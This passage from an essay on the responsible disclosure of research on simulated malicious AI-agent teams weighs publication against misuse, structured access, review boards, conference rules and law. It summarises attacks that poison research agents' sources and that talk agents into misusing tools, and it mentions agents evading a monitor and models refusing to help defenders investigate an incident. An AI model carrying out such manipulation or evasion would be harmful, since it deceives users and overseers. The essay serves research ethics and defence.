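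Without a repair, a promise to publish "once the issue is resolved" could also delay a paper for ever, while a fixed 90-day deadline might expire with nothing changed. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes a version of the security procedure for machine-learning models, with a shared register of flaws, but acknowledges that the existing system has no precedent for such cases.

For some findings from a simulation, researchers should still follow the old procedure and warn the product's maker before they publish. These include a particular message that makes a particular commercial model misbehave, and an ordinary software flaw that an agent finds along the way. Happe and colleagues point out that the duty to warn the software's maker doesn't depend on whether a person or a model found the flaw.

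### When publication helps defenders more

Other fields have dealt with flaws that had no easy fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed his own field's custom of openness, but locks, unlike software, can't be fixed with a download, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

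Shevlane and Dafoe use this case to show that the value of openness depends on the field. Their test is whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe place those who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves.

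How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew what was published, whether it brings more people to work on the problem, whether a good defence exists, and how easily that defence can spread. For software flaws, the maker can often write a repair in weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

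They argue this from the features of each field, not from measurements, and they wrote before anyone was building teams of language-model agents. They also leave out the other benefits of open science, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing. But the test works well within a single study, where some pages can pass and others fail. In the study of colluding fraud agents, banning suspicious accounts stopped most of the fraud, and a platform could act on that result because it can impose bans centrally. The swindlers' scripts would be much less useful to the platform, and a swindler could use them immediately.

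Even a defence can help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built in 2019 to write fake news, partly to learn how to detect it. Their detector worked, but when they used it to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could do the same.

One of Shevlane and Dafoe's rules is more debatable. They tell researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and not to excuse publishing on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same thing. The rule is sound for work that nobody has published yet, because if ten groups each excuse themselves by pointing to the other nine, all ten will publish something that none of them needed to. But Shevlane and Dafoe also apply it to work that adds only a little to what is already in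 print. There it seems too strict, because withholding a method that anyone can already download protects nobody, however many groups do it.

### Taking a study apart

A paper on a simulated malicious team has at least six parts that its authors can release separately. The ratings in this table are rough judgements for a typical study of fraud or manipulation, and could be different for a particular study.

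| Part of the study | Gain to defenders | Uplift to attackers | Cost to reproducibility if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | High if it points to a defence or an unexpected danger | Usually low | Total, since there is nothing left to test |
| Aggregate numbers | Moderate: they show which dangers deserve money | Very low | High: nobody can check the claim |
| Transcripts | High for people who build detectors, low for others | High, especially if they include failed attempts | Moderate: nobody can rescore the results |
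| Role descriptions | Low | High: they can be pasted into other scaffolds | High, because wording changes the results |
| Scaffold code | Moderate: defenders can test their own systems | High for an unusual design, low for a routine one | High |
| Defences | High | Low to moderate: they show what to avoid | High: nobody can confirm that they work |

Researchers should nearly always publish the finding and the aggregate numbers. Defenders can learn from them that the problem exists and how large it appeared to be, and the numbers are of little use to someone planning a fraud.

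The hardest decision is whether to publish the agents' role descriptions. They are of little use to a platform's security staff, and anyone could reuse them, so there is a strong case for withholding them. But without them, readers can't judge how much the success rate depends on how they were written. A paper could instead report how long the descriptions were, whether they included examples, whether they told the agents to avoid detection, and how much the result changed when somebody else wrote them. The full text could go to reviewers and to other researchers who need it.

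Scaffold code has a similar problem, but a neater solution. The researchers can publish results from a harmless version of the task, in which the agents try to smuggle a code word past a monitor, and let others check those results using a limited copy of the software. Outsiders can then find mistakes in the scoring, the counting of runs and the comparison between conditions, although they can't reproduce the fraud result itself. This makes sense only if the limited copy would be of little use for fraud, because otherwise an attacker could write new roles for it.

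The choice of what to publish also affects which attackers benefit. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a strong scientific insight mostly helps capable attackers who couldn't quite have reached it alone, while code mostly helps less capable ones, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. Publishing the full method without the code therefore hinders less capable attackers but does little to stop experts.

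### What recent release policies would stop

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published only some of the materials from their study, *FORGE*. They attacked research agents, which search the web and write long reports, by planting false documents among the sources the agents read. They withheld the finished documents, the scripts for making them and any tools for placing them online. They released the code for evaluating attacks, the overall results, simplified versions of their instructions and a defence.

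The defence reminds the agent of the user's original question each time it plans what to investigate next. Pan and colleagues measured the damage as the share of a report's claims that matched the planted ones, giving more weight to claims that shape how a reader sees the whole subject. On ten test questions, the defence reduced this share from 38.5 to 18.3 percent, while three existing defences left it between 23.9 and 29.3 percent. The defended reports also scored higher for quality, so people who run such agents have a reason to adopt the defence even if they don't expect an attack.

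This is much better than printing a complete attack prompt with no tested defence, as Tian and colleagues did in *Evil Geniuses*, but its protection is limited. Ten questions is a small sample, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to the defence could still get some false material through. They also explain the attack's design at length, so withholding the documents would stop someone from copying them but wouldn't stop a competent reader from making new ones. In their ethics section, they don't mention notifying the maintainers of the three research agents they tested.

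In *David vs. Goliath* (February 2026), Nellessen and Kachman trained a small model to talk another agent into misusing its tools. They chose to release the code and the full transcripts of attacks on open-weight models, but to withhold the messages that had worked against commercial models still in service. They also planned to contact the makers of the commercial models before the release.

For the commercial models, this is a sensible use of the old procedure, because each has a maker who can study the messages and respond. It serves users of open-weight models less well, because the makers can't repair copies that have already been downloaded. If those users hear about the published attacks, they can at least run them against their own systems.

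A larger weakness is that Nellessen and Kachman also list the trained attacking model among the things they release. That model wrote the messages they withheld, so anyone who has it may be able to produce similar ones. They report that it succeeded 56 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025 that it was not trained against, though it almost always failed against some other models. Withholding the messages would stop readers from copying them out of the paper, and might give the makers of the targeted models a few weeks to respond, but it wouldn't stop someone who downloads the attacker. Any danger that justified withholding the messages therefore seems to be a reason to withhold the model too.

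Leaving out one component can fail to separate good uses from bad ones, as an older example shows. Microsoft researchers who built a chatbot called DialoGPT worried about its offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observes that users either couldn't use the chatbot at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and could use all of it.

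Licences that forbid misuse, such as the one planned for ROME's test cases, deter companies more than criminals, though they might help a website justify removing a copy.

Each of these measures has some use. A delay gives defenders time, withholding scripts discourages people with little skill, and a licence discourages people who obey the law. Researchers need to say whom they are worried about. A team worried about unskilled attackers can reasonably publish its method and withhold its scripts, but this would make little sense against a state's intelligence service, which can write its own scripts.

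### Access without release

Shevlane argues that software developers have another option besides publishing or hiding their work, which is to let people use it remotely without giving them a copy. Under this arrangement, called structured access, the owner of a dangerous artefact vets users, limits what they may use it for, and tries to prevent them from rebuilding or altering it to escape those limits. Some laboratories that print DNA to order already work like this, screening each request for dangerous sequences.

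Structured access deals with two problems that remain when researchers share files privately. A recipient can pass a file on, and the sender can't take it back if it later proves more dangerous than expected. Structured access lets the owner watch how people use the tool and withdraw it if necessary. The power to withdraw is especially valuable for scaffolds, which may become more dangerous with each new model.

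A university could keep a simulated fraud team on its own server and let other researchers submit defences to test against it. The university would return a success rate and some examples, but not the scaffold. It could also run submitted detectors on stored transcripts and return only the scores. The computer worm researchers are working on an access process for their code.

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes some limits on security work for people who verify their identity. The company later added higher tiers for people who could prove they were defenders, with access to a model trained specifically for security. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks applicants for identification and a professional reason, and says these checks won't prevent all misuse.

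Whoever decides who counts as a defender may decide unfairly. Happe and colleagues worry that because American and Chinese companies make most of the widely used models, researchers elsewhere depend on gatekeepers they can't influence. Governments may also interfere, as in April 2026, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI's answer is to use objective criteria and admit legitimate defenders of all sizes. Objective criteria help, but the company still chooses them. Shevlane suggests that outside bodies could make the decisions, or that governments could regulate them. For a university with one dangerous scaffold, a small committee from outside the research team would be a reasonable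 start.

Restrictions may also block defenders when they most need access, as happened when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate the July attack. Forlini identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and says they refused much of the work. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running it in-house also meant that the attackers' data and the stolen credentials never left the company, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

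Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", although people could cite it as proof that restricting access hurts defenders and leaves attackers unrestricted. The company advised others to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before they need it. The incident also differs slightly from a refused application. Automatic filters blocked Hugging Face because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder, a mistake that vetting people in advance should prevent. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack.

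So the incident counts heavily against a system that starts checking credentials during an emergency, but less against structured access in general. It also shows the value of an alternative that no gatekeeper controls. Happe and colleagues favour open-weight models because defenders can use them freely, but recommend that anyone who builds a model with offensive abilities keep it closed and vet its users. These recommendations conflict, since an open-weight model good enough to investigate an attack may well be good enough to carry one out.

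### A worked case: the payment fraud

In this invented case, a university team uses a commercial model and an imitation payment service to simulate a gang of fraudsters. One run produces a scheme that looks as if it would work on real customers. Twelve companies offer this type of service, and the scheme would probably work against all of them, because it depends on a convenient feature they share and on how customers use it. No one has evidence that criminals know about the scheme.

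The team could follow this plan:

| When | Recipient | What the team sends |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The person named in advance to handle dangerous results | The complete record, moved to encrypted storage |
| Days 2 to 7 | Two experienced fraud investigators, bound to confidentiality | The scheme, with a request to judge whether it would work |
| Day 8 | The financial regulator and the model's maker | To the regulator, a summary and a list of the companies; to the maker, the relevant transcripts |
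| Day 10 | The fraud departments of all twelve companies, on the same day | The weak point, signs to look for in payment records, and an offer to help test a defence |
| Day 90 | The public | The general finding, aggregate numbers and a broad account of the defence |
| Month 12 | The companies and the regulator, then perhaps the public | Results of a new test, and a decision about naming the type of service |

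The investigators review the scheme before anyone warns the twelve fraud departments, because agents often write plans that only look competent and a false alarm would waste the departments' time. They judge the scheme on paper because testing it on customers, though more reliable, would mean committing the fraud.

The team tells all twelve companies on the same day so that none gains an advantage over the others and criminals don't learn of the fraud through one company before another has been warned. Because any of the companies could leak what it receives, they get what they need to recognise the fraud and change the service, but not the role descriptions or the scaffold, which wouldn't help them do either. The model's maker gets transcripts because it can search its customers' activity for similar conversations. If the team had used a downloaded model, nobody could run that search, although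 the maker could still use the transcripts to train a later version.

The companies' first task is to search their old payment records for signs of the scheme. Suppose two of them find that criminals are already using it. Secrecy then protects customers much less, and the best argument for full disclosure applies, which is that people are losing money to something they could guard against if they knew about it. The companies and the regulator should warn customers that same day and tell them what to refuse or check. The warning still doesn't need to explain how criminals carry out the fraud.

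Suppose instead that they find nothing. Over the next two months, three companies test a defence on their records, and it would flag most payments of this kind while delaying few honest ones. By day 90, nine of the twelve companies have adopted it, and those nine serve 85 percent of the customers. One small company says it needs another six months, and two haven't replied.

The team can't point to a day when this problem is fixed, so it keeps to the publication date it announced at the start. It can do this because the paper gives only the general finding, without the scheme or the type of payment service. That adds little to anyone's risk and lets other researchers and payment companies look for similar weaknesses. Publishing the full scheme would expose the remaining 15 percent of customers without giving the other nine companies any new information.

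The vagueness means the deadline puts less pressure on the two companies that haven't replied, because customers who don't know that the finding concerns them can't ask whether the company has acted. This is why the regulator received a list of companies on day 8. Unlike a university, it can demand an answer, and if none comes, it can warn those companies' customers directly. If the regulator does nothing either, the team may have to name the type of service earlier than it wanted to, still without describing the scheme.

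Other scientists also need a way to check a paper that leaves out its most striking result. The journal's reviewers read the scheme and the role descriptions under supervision, just as the drug-discovery paper's reviewers saw details that were withheld from its readers. After publication, vetted researchers can test their own detectors on the stored transcripts through the university's server. A committee from outside the team, including someone from a smaller payment company, decides on applications within ten working days. It publishes its criteria and the number of applications it refuses. It approves the twelve fraud departments in advance, because a company under attack can't wait ten days.

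After a year, the team runs the scaffold again with a newer model against an imitation of the improved service. It also asks the companies whether the defence has caught anything. If the gang finds a way around the defence, the team goes back to the companies and sets a new disclosure deadline. If the defence holds and the slow companies have caught up, the team can name the type of service and publish more about how the defence works, apart from the exact signs that trigger it. The team still withholds the scheme, because the companies have had what they need for a year and fraudsters are the people most likely to want the remaining details.

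## What papers report and what reviewers and laws require

The team in the payment-fraud example decided in advance whom to warn and what to withhold. If researchers report such decisions at all, they usually do so in a short ethics statement in their paper.

### An audit of 54 papers

*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined how researchers discussed the ethics of building 15 prototype hacking agents. The researchers mentioned ethical considerations for 13 of them, and their main reasons for doing the work were to prepare defenders for attackers who use AI and to give more organisations access to penetration testing. Happe and Cito have since retitled the audit *Recognition Without Mitigation* and extended it to 54 papers on autonomous attack prototypes from 2023 to 2026, which they compared on eleven points.

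The blunter title fits the figures, since fewer than a third of the papers offered a countermeasure and only four weighed harms against benefits. A missing countermeasure isn't always a fault, because one team can measure a danger and leave the defence to people better at building one. The other 50 papers' failure to weigh harms against benefits is harder to excuse, because doing so takes some thought but no further experiments.

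The audit covers penetration-testing agents, so its percentages don't apply to studies of simulated swindlers or propagandists. Ren and colleagues, for instance, tested several defences in both of their studies. The audit also records only what researchers wrote, which may differ from what they did. One team may have warned every affected company but cut the sentence saying so to fit a page limit. Another may report in good faith that its network was sealed and be wrong, as Anthropic was about its test environments. The audit therefore can't distinguish careless teams from careful ones that didn't report their precautions.

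Trends over time need the same caution. Once a conference requires an ethics section, every paper it accepts will have one, whether or not researchers changed how they run experiments.

### The Menlo principles and a simulated gang

Computer security researchers have had a shared set of ethical principles since 2012. Matthew Salganik describes their origin in *Four principles*, part of Bit by Bit, his textbook on social research in the digital age. The US rules for research on people are based on the Belmont Report of 1979, and universities enforce them through institutional review boards, committees that approve studies before they begin. In 2010, after ethical failures by computer security researchers, the Department of Homeland Security set up a commission to write a guide like Belmont for research on information and communication technology. The commission's guide, *The Menlo Report*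 (2012), keeps Belmont's principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and adds respect for law and public interest.

Respect for persons mainly requires that people take part in research voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. A simulated pensioner doesn't need to consent, but the principle also protects people who are affected by a study without being its subjects, such as the software maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to wear down.

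It also protects the people who read the output. Badhe needed five raters to judge telephone scams, and a study of blackmail or extremist recruitment would need people to read much worse material. Researchers should tell raters what kind of material to expect, limit how much they read in a day and let them stop without losing pay. Someone who has been a victim of the crime being studied may want to decline before seeing any transcripts. Using a model as the judge reduces the exposure, but someone still has to check the model's verdicts.

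The principle of beneficence requires researchers to assess probable harms and benefits systematically, then increase the benefits and reduce the harms. For a simulated team of malicious agents, the assessment should include harm to raters and research staff, and the risk that criminals will use the results.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. If a platform tuned its warnings on the fraud study's simulated victims, who were all 65 or younger, it would have no evidence that the warnings helped older customers. Many reports about possible attacks can also burden a small open-source project more than a large company, because the company can assign staff to read them while the project's volunteers have to do so in their spare time.

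The last principle covers obeying the law, being open about methods and results, and being accountable. Openness conflicts with withholding a dangerous scaffold, and the principles don't settle which should take priority. The computer worm researchers chose a reasonable compromise, planning to publish their containment methods but restrict access to the worm. Accountability is simpler, because it mainly requires a named person who will answer questions after publication.

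Researchers can't assume that a review board will apply all this for them. Under the US rules, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains data. The rules also tell boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study. A board that receives a proposal for a fraud simulation without human raters can therefore correctly decide that it has nothing to review. When a paper states that the board required no approval, this means only that the study fell outside the board's remit, and the board has not judged whether a criminal could use the results.

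### What conferences ask for

Conferences have more influence than review boards over how researchers report this work. USENIX Security, one of the main security conferences, began requiring every submission to discuss ethics for its 2025 meeting. It also made sharing research materials the default, so researchers have to explain why they withhold anything. That rule is good for most research, but it is an odd fit for a simulated malicious team, because researchers have to justify withholding a fraud script while the sharing rule doesn't require them to justify releasing one. The ethics discussion therefore has to address whether the script should be released.

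For several years, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, has expected authors who find a vulnerability to protect the affected users. Its calls for papers describe a delay of 45 to 90 days between telling the vendor and publishing as consistent with that duty. The rule fits well when an agent discovers a flaw in a web browser, but not when a team of agents exploits customers' trust in a familiar voice.

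Many studies of agents go to machine-learning conferences instead. NeurIPS, the largest of them, has required a checklist since 2021. Authors have to state whether they discuss the possible harms of their work to society and whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They may answer yes, no or not applicable, with a short justification, and "no" isn't in itself a reason for rejection. Reviewers who have concerns can send the paper to separate ethics reviewers.

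The safeguards question gives language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples, which leaves a gap. A researcher whose scaffold runs on somebody else's model could honestly answer "not applicable" and then release a working team of fraud agents. Adding the words "or software that directs a model" would close the gap.

Conferences also review only the papers submitted to them. Tian and colleagues could post the *Evil Geniuses* preprint, with its complete attack prompt, without passing any conference's ethics review. If a conference later rejected such a paper, the preprint would still be online.

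### What a reviewer can check

Reviewers read a paper months after the experiments, usually without pay and alongside several others. Some claims about safety are within their reach if they ask for the right material:

| Claim in the paper | What a reviewer can check | What the reviewer still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| The agents ran on an isolated network | The design, the configuration files and a sample of the logs | Whether the isolation held during every run |
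| The researchers warned the affected companies | The dates and the messages, shown in confidence | Whether other companies needed a warning |
| The team succeeded in 40 percent of runs | The role descriptions, transcripts and scoring | How many versions the researchers tried and discarded |
| Attackers would gain little | A comparison with tools that anyone can already download | What the scaffold will do with next year's models |
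| The paper leaves out the dangerous parts | Whether a competent reader could rebuild them | Who already has a copy |

Role descriptions are the hardest item to get. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that some researchers release their instructions in full, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming without describing the instructions. Feffer and colleagues call results without instructions "uninterpretable". That's too strong for a claim that a model can do something, since one verified success can establish that, but it's about right for a claim that one model is safer than another.

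Feffer and colleagues want researchers to disclose at least the general properties of their instructions, such as length, examples and definitions of harm. A reviewer should get the full text in confidence. Even the full text may be incomplete, because they note that organisers of in-person exercises may have clarified the instructions aloud in ways the reports don't capture. The written instructions are similarly incomplete in a study of agents when a researcher restarts a stalled run with a hint.

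Reviewers have the least influence over whether a study is done, because they see it afterwards. A reviewer can point out that a study could have used a harmless code word instead of a fraud script, but by then the script exists.

### Review before the work starts

The strongest reason to hold the review earlier is that researchers can still easily choose a less useful crime, keep the agents off the internet or drop the idea. After a year's work, each of these changes would mean discarding some of that work. In *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, the companion to the Menlo Report, Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) describe the pressure on researchers to publish, win tenure and deliver what they promised in grant proposals, and note that these incentives can conflict with ethical considerations. The conflict is stronger once a paper is finished,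 because the ethical objection is then the only remaining obstacle to the researchers' reward.

By 2011, two teams of biologists had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board reviewed the teams' papers only after the viruses had been made. It recommended that the journals leave out key details, then reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year.

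Later US government rules moved the decision to an earlier stage. A 2014 policy required institutions to screen work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of effect, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. A broader policy followed in 2024, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it, so anyone borrowing from this system would do better to use its general idea than its details.

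Happe and colleagues apply the idea to hacking agents. They suggest that the most dangerous capabilities may need oversight similar to laboratory biosafety levels, possibly including review boards with a specific mandate to judge how a new attack tool might spread. Their example is a research model that can sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, which researchers should test only in isolation and shouldn't publish openly. The boards they describe would act before publication. Judging by the bird flu case, that is too late for the most dangerous work, so the boards could also review research proposals.

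Happe and colleagues also state the main objection, which is that setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, and this limits abuse, while almost anyone can afford to run an existing language model. Oversight is also easier in biology because somebody can ask questions when a scientist seeks a building, materials, staff or a grant, while a person who wants to simulate a gang of fraudsters needs only a laptop and an account.

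This objection shows that review can't stop criminals from building agent teams. It is weaker against a system meant for researchers, because they want grants, publications, a university affiliation and, increasingly, verified access to the strongest models, all of which other people control. Funders, conferences and AI companies could each ask for proof of prior review. Some people would still avoid review, such as a student working alone with a downloaded model, but that student will probably want to publish eventually.

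An approved simulation can become more dangerous when the researchers switch to a newer model, a problem biology committees rarely face. Approval should therefore cover a specific scaffold and named models, and the team should return for review when it changes either.

Review can also cause harmful delays, particularly for defenders who are racing against attackers. Matching the level of review to what the agents can access would limit most of the delay to riskier studies. For agents that can only write to one another, a page of answers and an hour with an uninvolved colleague might be enough. A study with real tools needs a committee that includes someone who knows how agents escape, and few universities have such a committee.

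Where there is no laboratory to license, institutions can set requirements for researchers. Happe and colleagues recall an older debate about whether it is ethical to teach students to hack. Scholars who examined the question concluded that defenders need the training, and proposed codes of conduct, supervision and certification. Similarly, a university could require a doctoral student who wants to build a simulated fraud gang to get a supervisor's signed approval and take a short course on containment.

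Review before the work also needs to be enforceable. The Zurich researchers broke the forum's rules despite their ethics committee's advice. A committee that can only advise will mostly improve studies by researchers who are already inclined to follow its advice.

### A dual-use assessment at submission

Happe and colleagues make a smaller proposal that conferences could adopt immediately. They want publication venues to require a structured dual-use assessment alongside the methods section. It would cover the balance between defenders and attackers, the safeguards, whether anyone can reverse the release, and how easily others could put the software to use. For an invented simulation of telephone fraud, the answers might look like this:

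| Heading | An answer that a reviewer can use |
|---|---|
| Defenders and attackers | Two banks have agreed to test the detector; the scripts are no more convincing than public recordings, but the scaffold can hold many calls at once |
| Safeguards | The agents had no telephone connection, and an outside colleague checked this before the first run |
| Reversibility | The scaffold stays on the university's server, so the team can withdraw access; nobody can withdraw the published description |
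| Ease of use | With the scaffold, a person without programming skills could run the gang for a few dollars a day |

The last answer is uncomfortable to give, so a fixed heading is better than a free paragraph. In an open-ended ethics statement, a researcher can discuss good intentions and leave out the harm that misuse could cause. A fixed form also lets a reviewer compare papers and notice when one leaves blank a box that another answers seriously.

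Happe and colleagues propose adding a safety review of the scaffold, in which its makers would list the actions it is designed to refuse, the actions it can't reliably refuse because the model's behaviour is unpredictable, and what could happen if someone modified it. The second list is the most useful, because users of a hacking agent need to know whether its limit on targets is only a sentence in its instructions.

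The proposal's weakness is that researchers would assess their own work after finishing it, when they have a strong incentive to conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks. A simple fix would be to write an assessment before the first run, deposit it with a date and submit it with the final version. Reviewers could then see which dangers the team had expected, which it discovered later and which it stopped mentioning.

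### Permission from the model's maker

Companies that offer models over the internet generally forbid customers to use them for fraud or to get around their safety measures, though Anthropic's usage policy has made an exception for people with its prior authorisation. Simulating a gang of swindlers may break such terms even if the study is careful and the victims are fictional, and the company can close the researchers' account. Written permission is worth seeking for this reason, and also because the company's security staff may otherwise mistake the simulation for a real criminal operation and spend time investigating it.

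Permission from the model's maker covers only the use of the model. It doesn't authorise an attack on anyone else's computer or replace the consent of people the agents might contact. Researchers who download an open-weight model don't need an account, but the model's licence may still restrict how they use it.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and his colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow agreed disclosure rules, or suspend their accounts. Longpre's group worried mainly that fear of being sued or losing an account discourages good-faith testing. The group also objected that companies which run their own access programmes can choose their critics. Several hundred people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

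Security researchers in the United States already have a limited version of the legal protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research conducted in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't bind private companies or states, and a later administration can withdraw it. In October 2024 the US government declined to give AI researchers a copyright exemption for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful output.

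A safe harbour would suit a researcher who tests whether one company's model will assist a fraud. It is less suited to building a complete team of fraud agents, because the danger then extends to people outside the agreement between the company and the researcher. A reasonable safe harbour would protect the experiment but would not cover the release of its scaffold, which would need its own justification.

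### The European research exemptions

The European Union's AI Act contains two exemptions that matter for simulated teams. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A simulated team that stays on a university's isolated machines seems to fall safely within both exemptions. If the researchers connect it to real mailboxes, they may lose the second exemption and have to rely on the first.

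Happe and colleagues warn that publishing an agent under an open-source licence might count as putting it into service, which would bring it back under the Act if it belongs to the high-risk class. That class covers uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, so a fraud simulation doesn't obviously belong in it.

The Act's bans may be a bigger concern. One covers systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and Happe and colleagues think it restricts using agents for social engineering in red teaming. The Act's exception for free and open-source software doesn't extend to banned systems. A researcher could argue that a published scaffold is a research tool that harms nobody until a criminal runs it, but the Act's wording doesn't clearly settle whether that argument would succeed. A team planning to publish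 one should ask a lawyer first.

An experiment that falls outside the AI Act can still be illegal. Laws against fraud and computer intrusion apply if an agent reaches a real person, and data-protection law applies if the researchers build simulated victims from real people's records.

Broad export controls can restrict work they were not meant to restrict. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of countries coordinates controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to its list. Happe and colleagues recount that the wording hindered ordinary security work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. After researchers and large companies protested between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to implement the original version, and the arrangement's scope became narrower. Happe and colleagues recommend that any future rule on attack agents include explicit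 research exemptions and narrow definitions, and that security researchers help draft it.

Even a well-drafted law would have limited effect, because criminals ignore it and a strict national rule can push the work to another country. Happe and colleagues add a timing problem called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people don't have enough experience with a technology to regulate it accurately, and by the time they do, their habits are hard to change. Happe and colleagues think research standards could help in the meantime, since a conference can change its submission form in a year.
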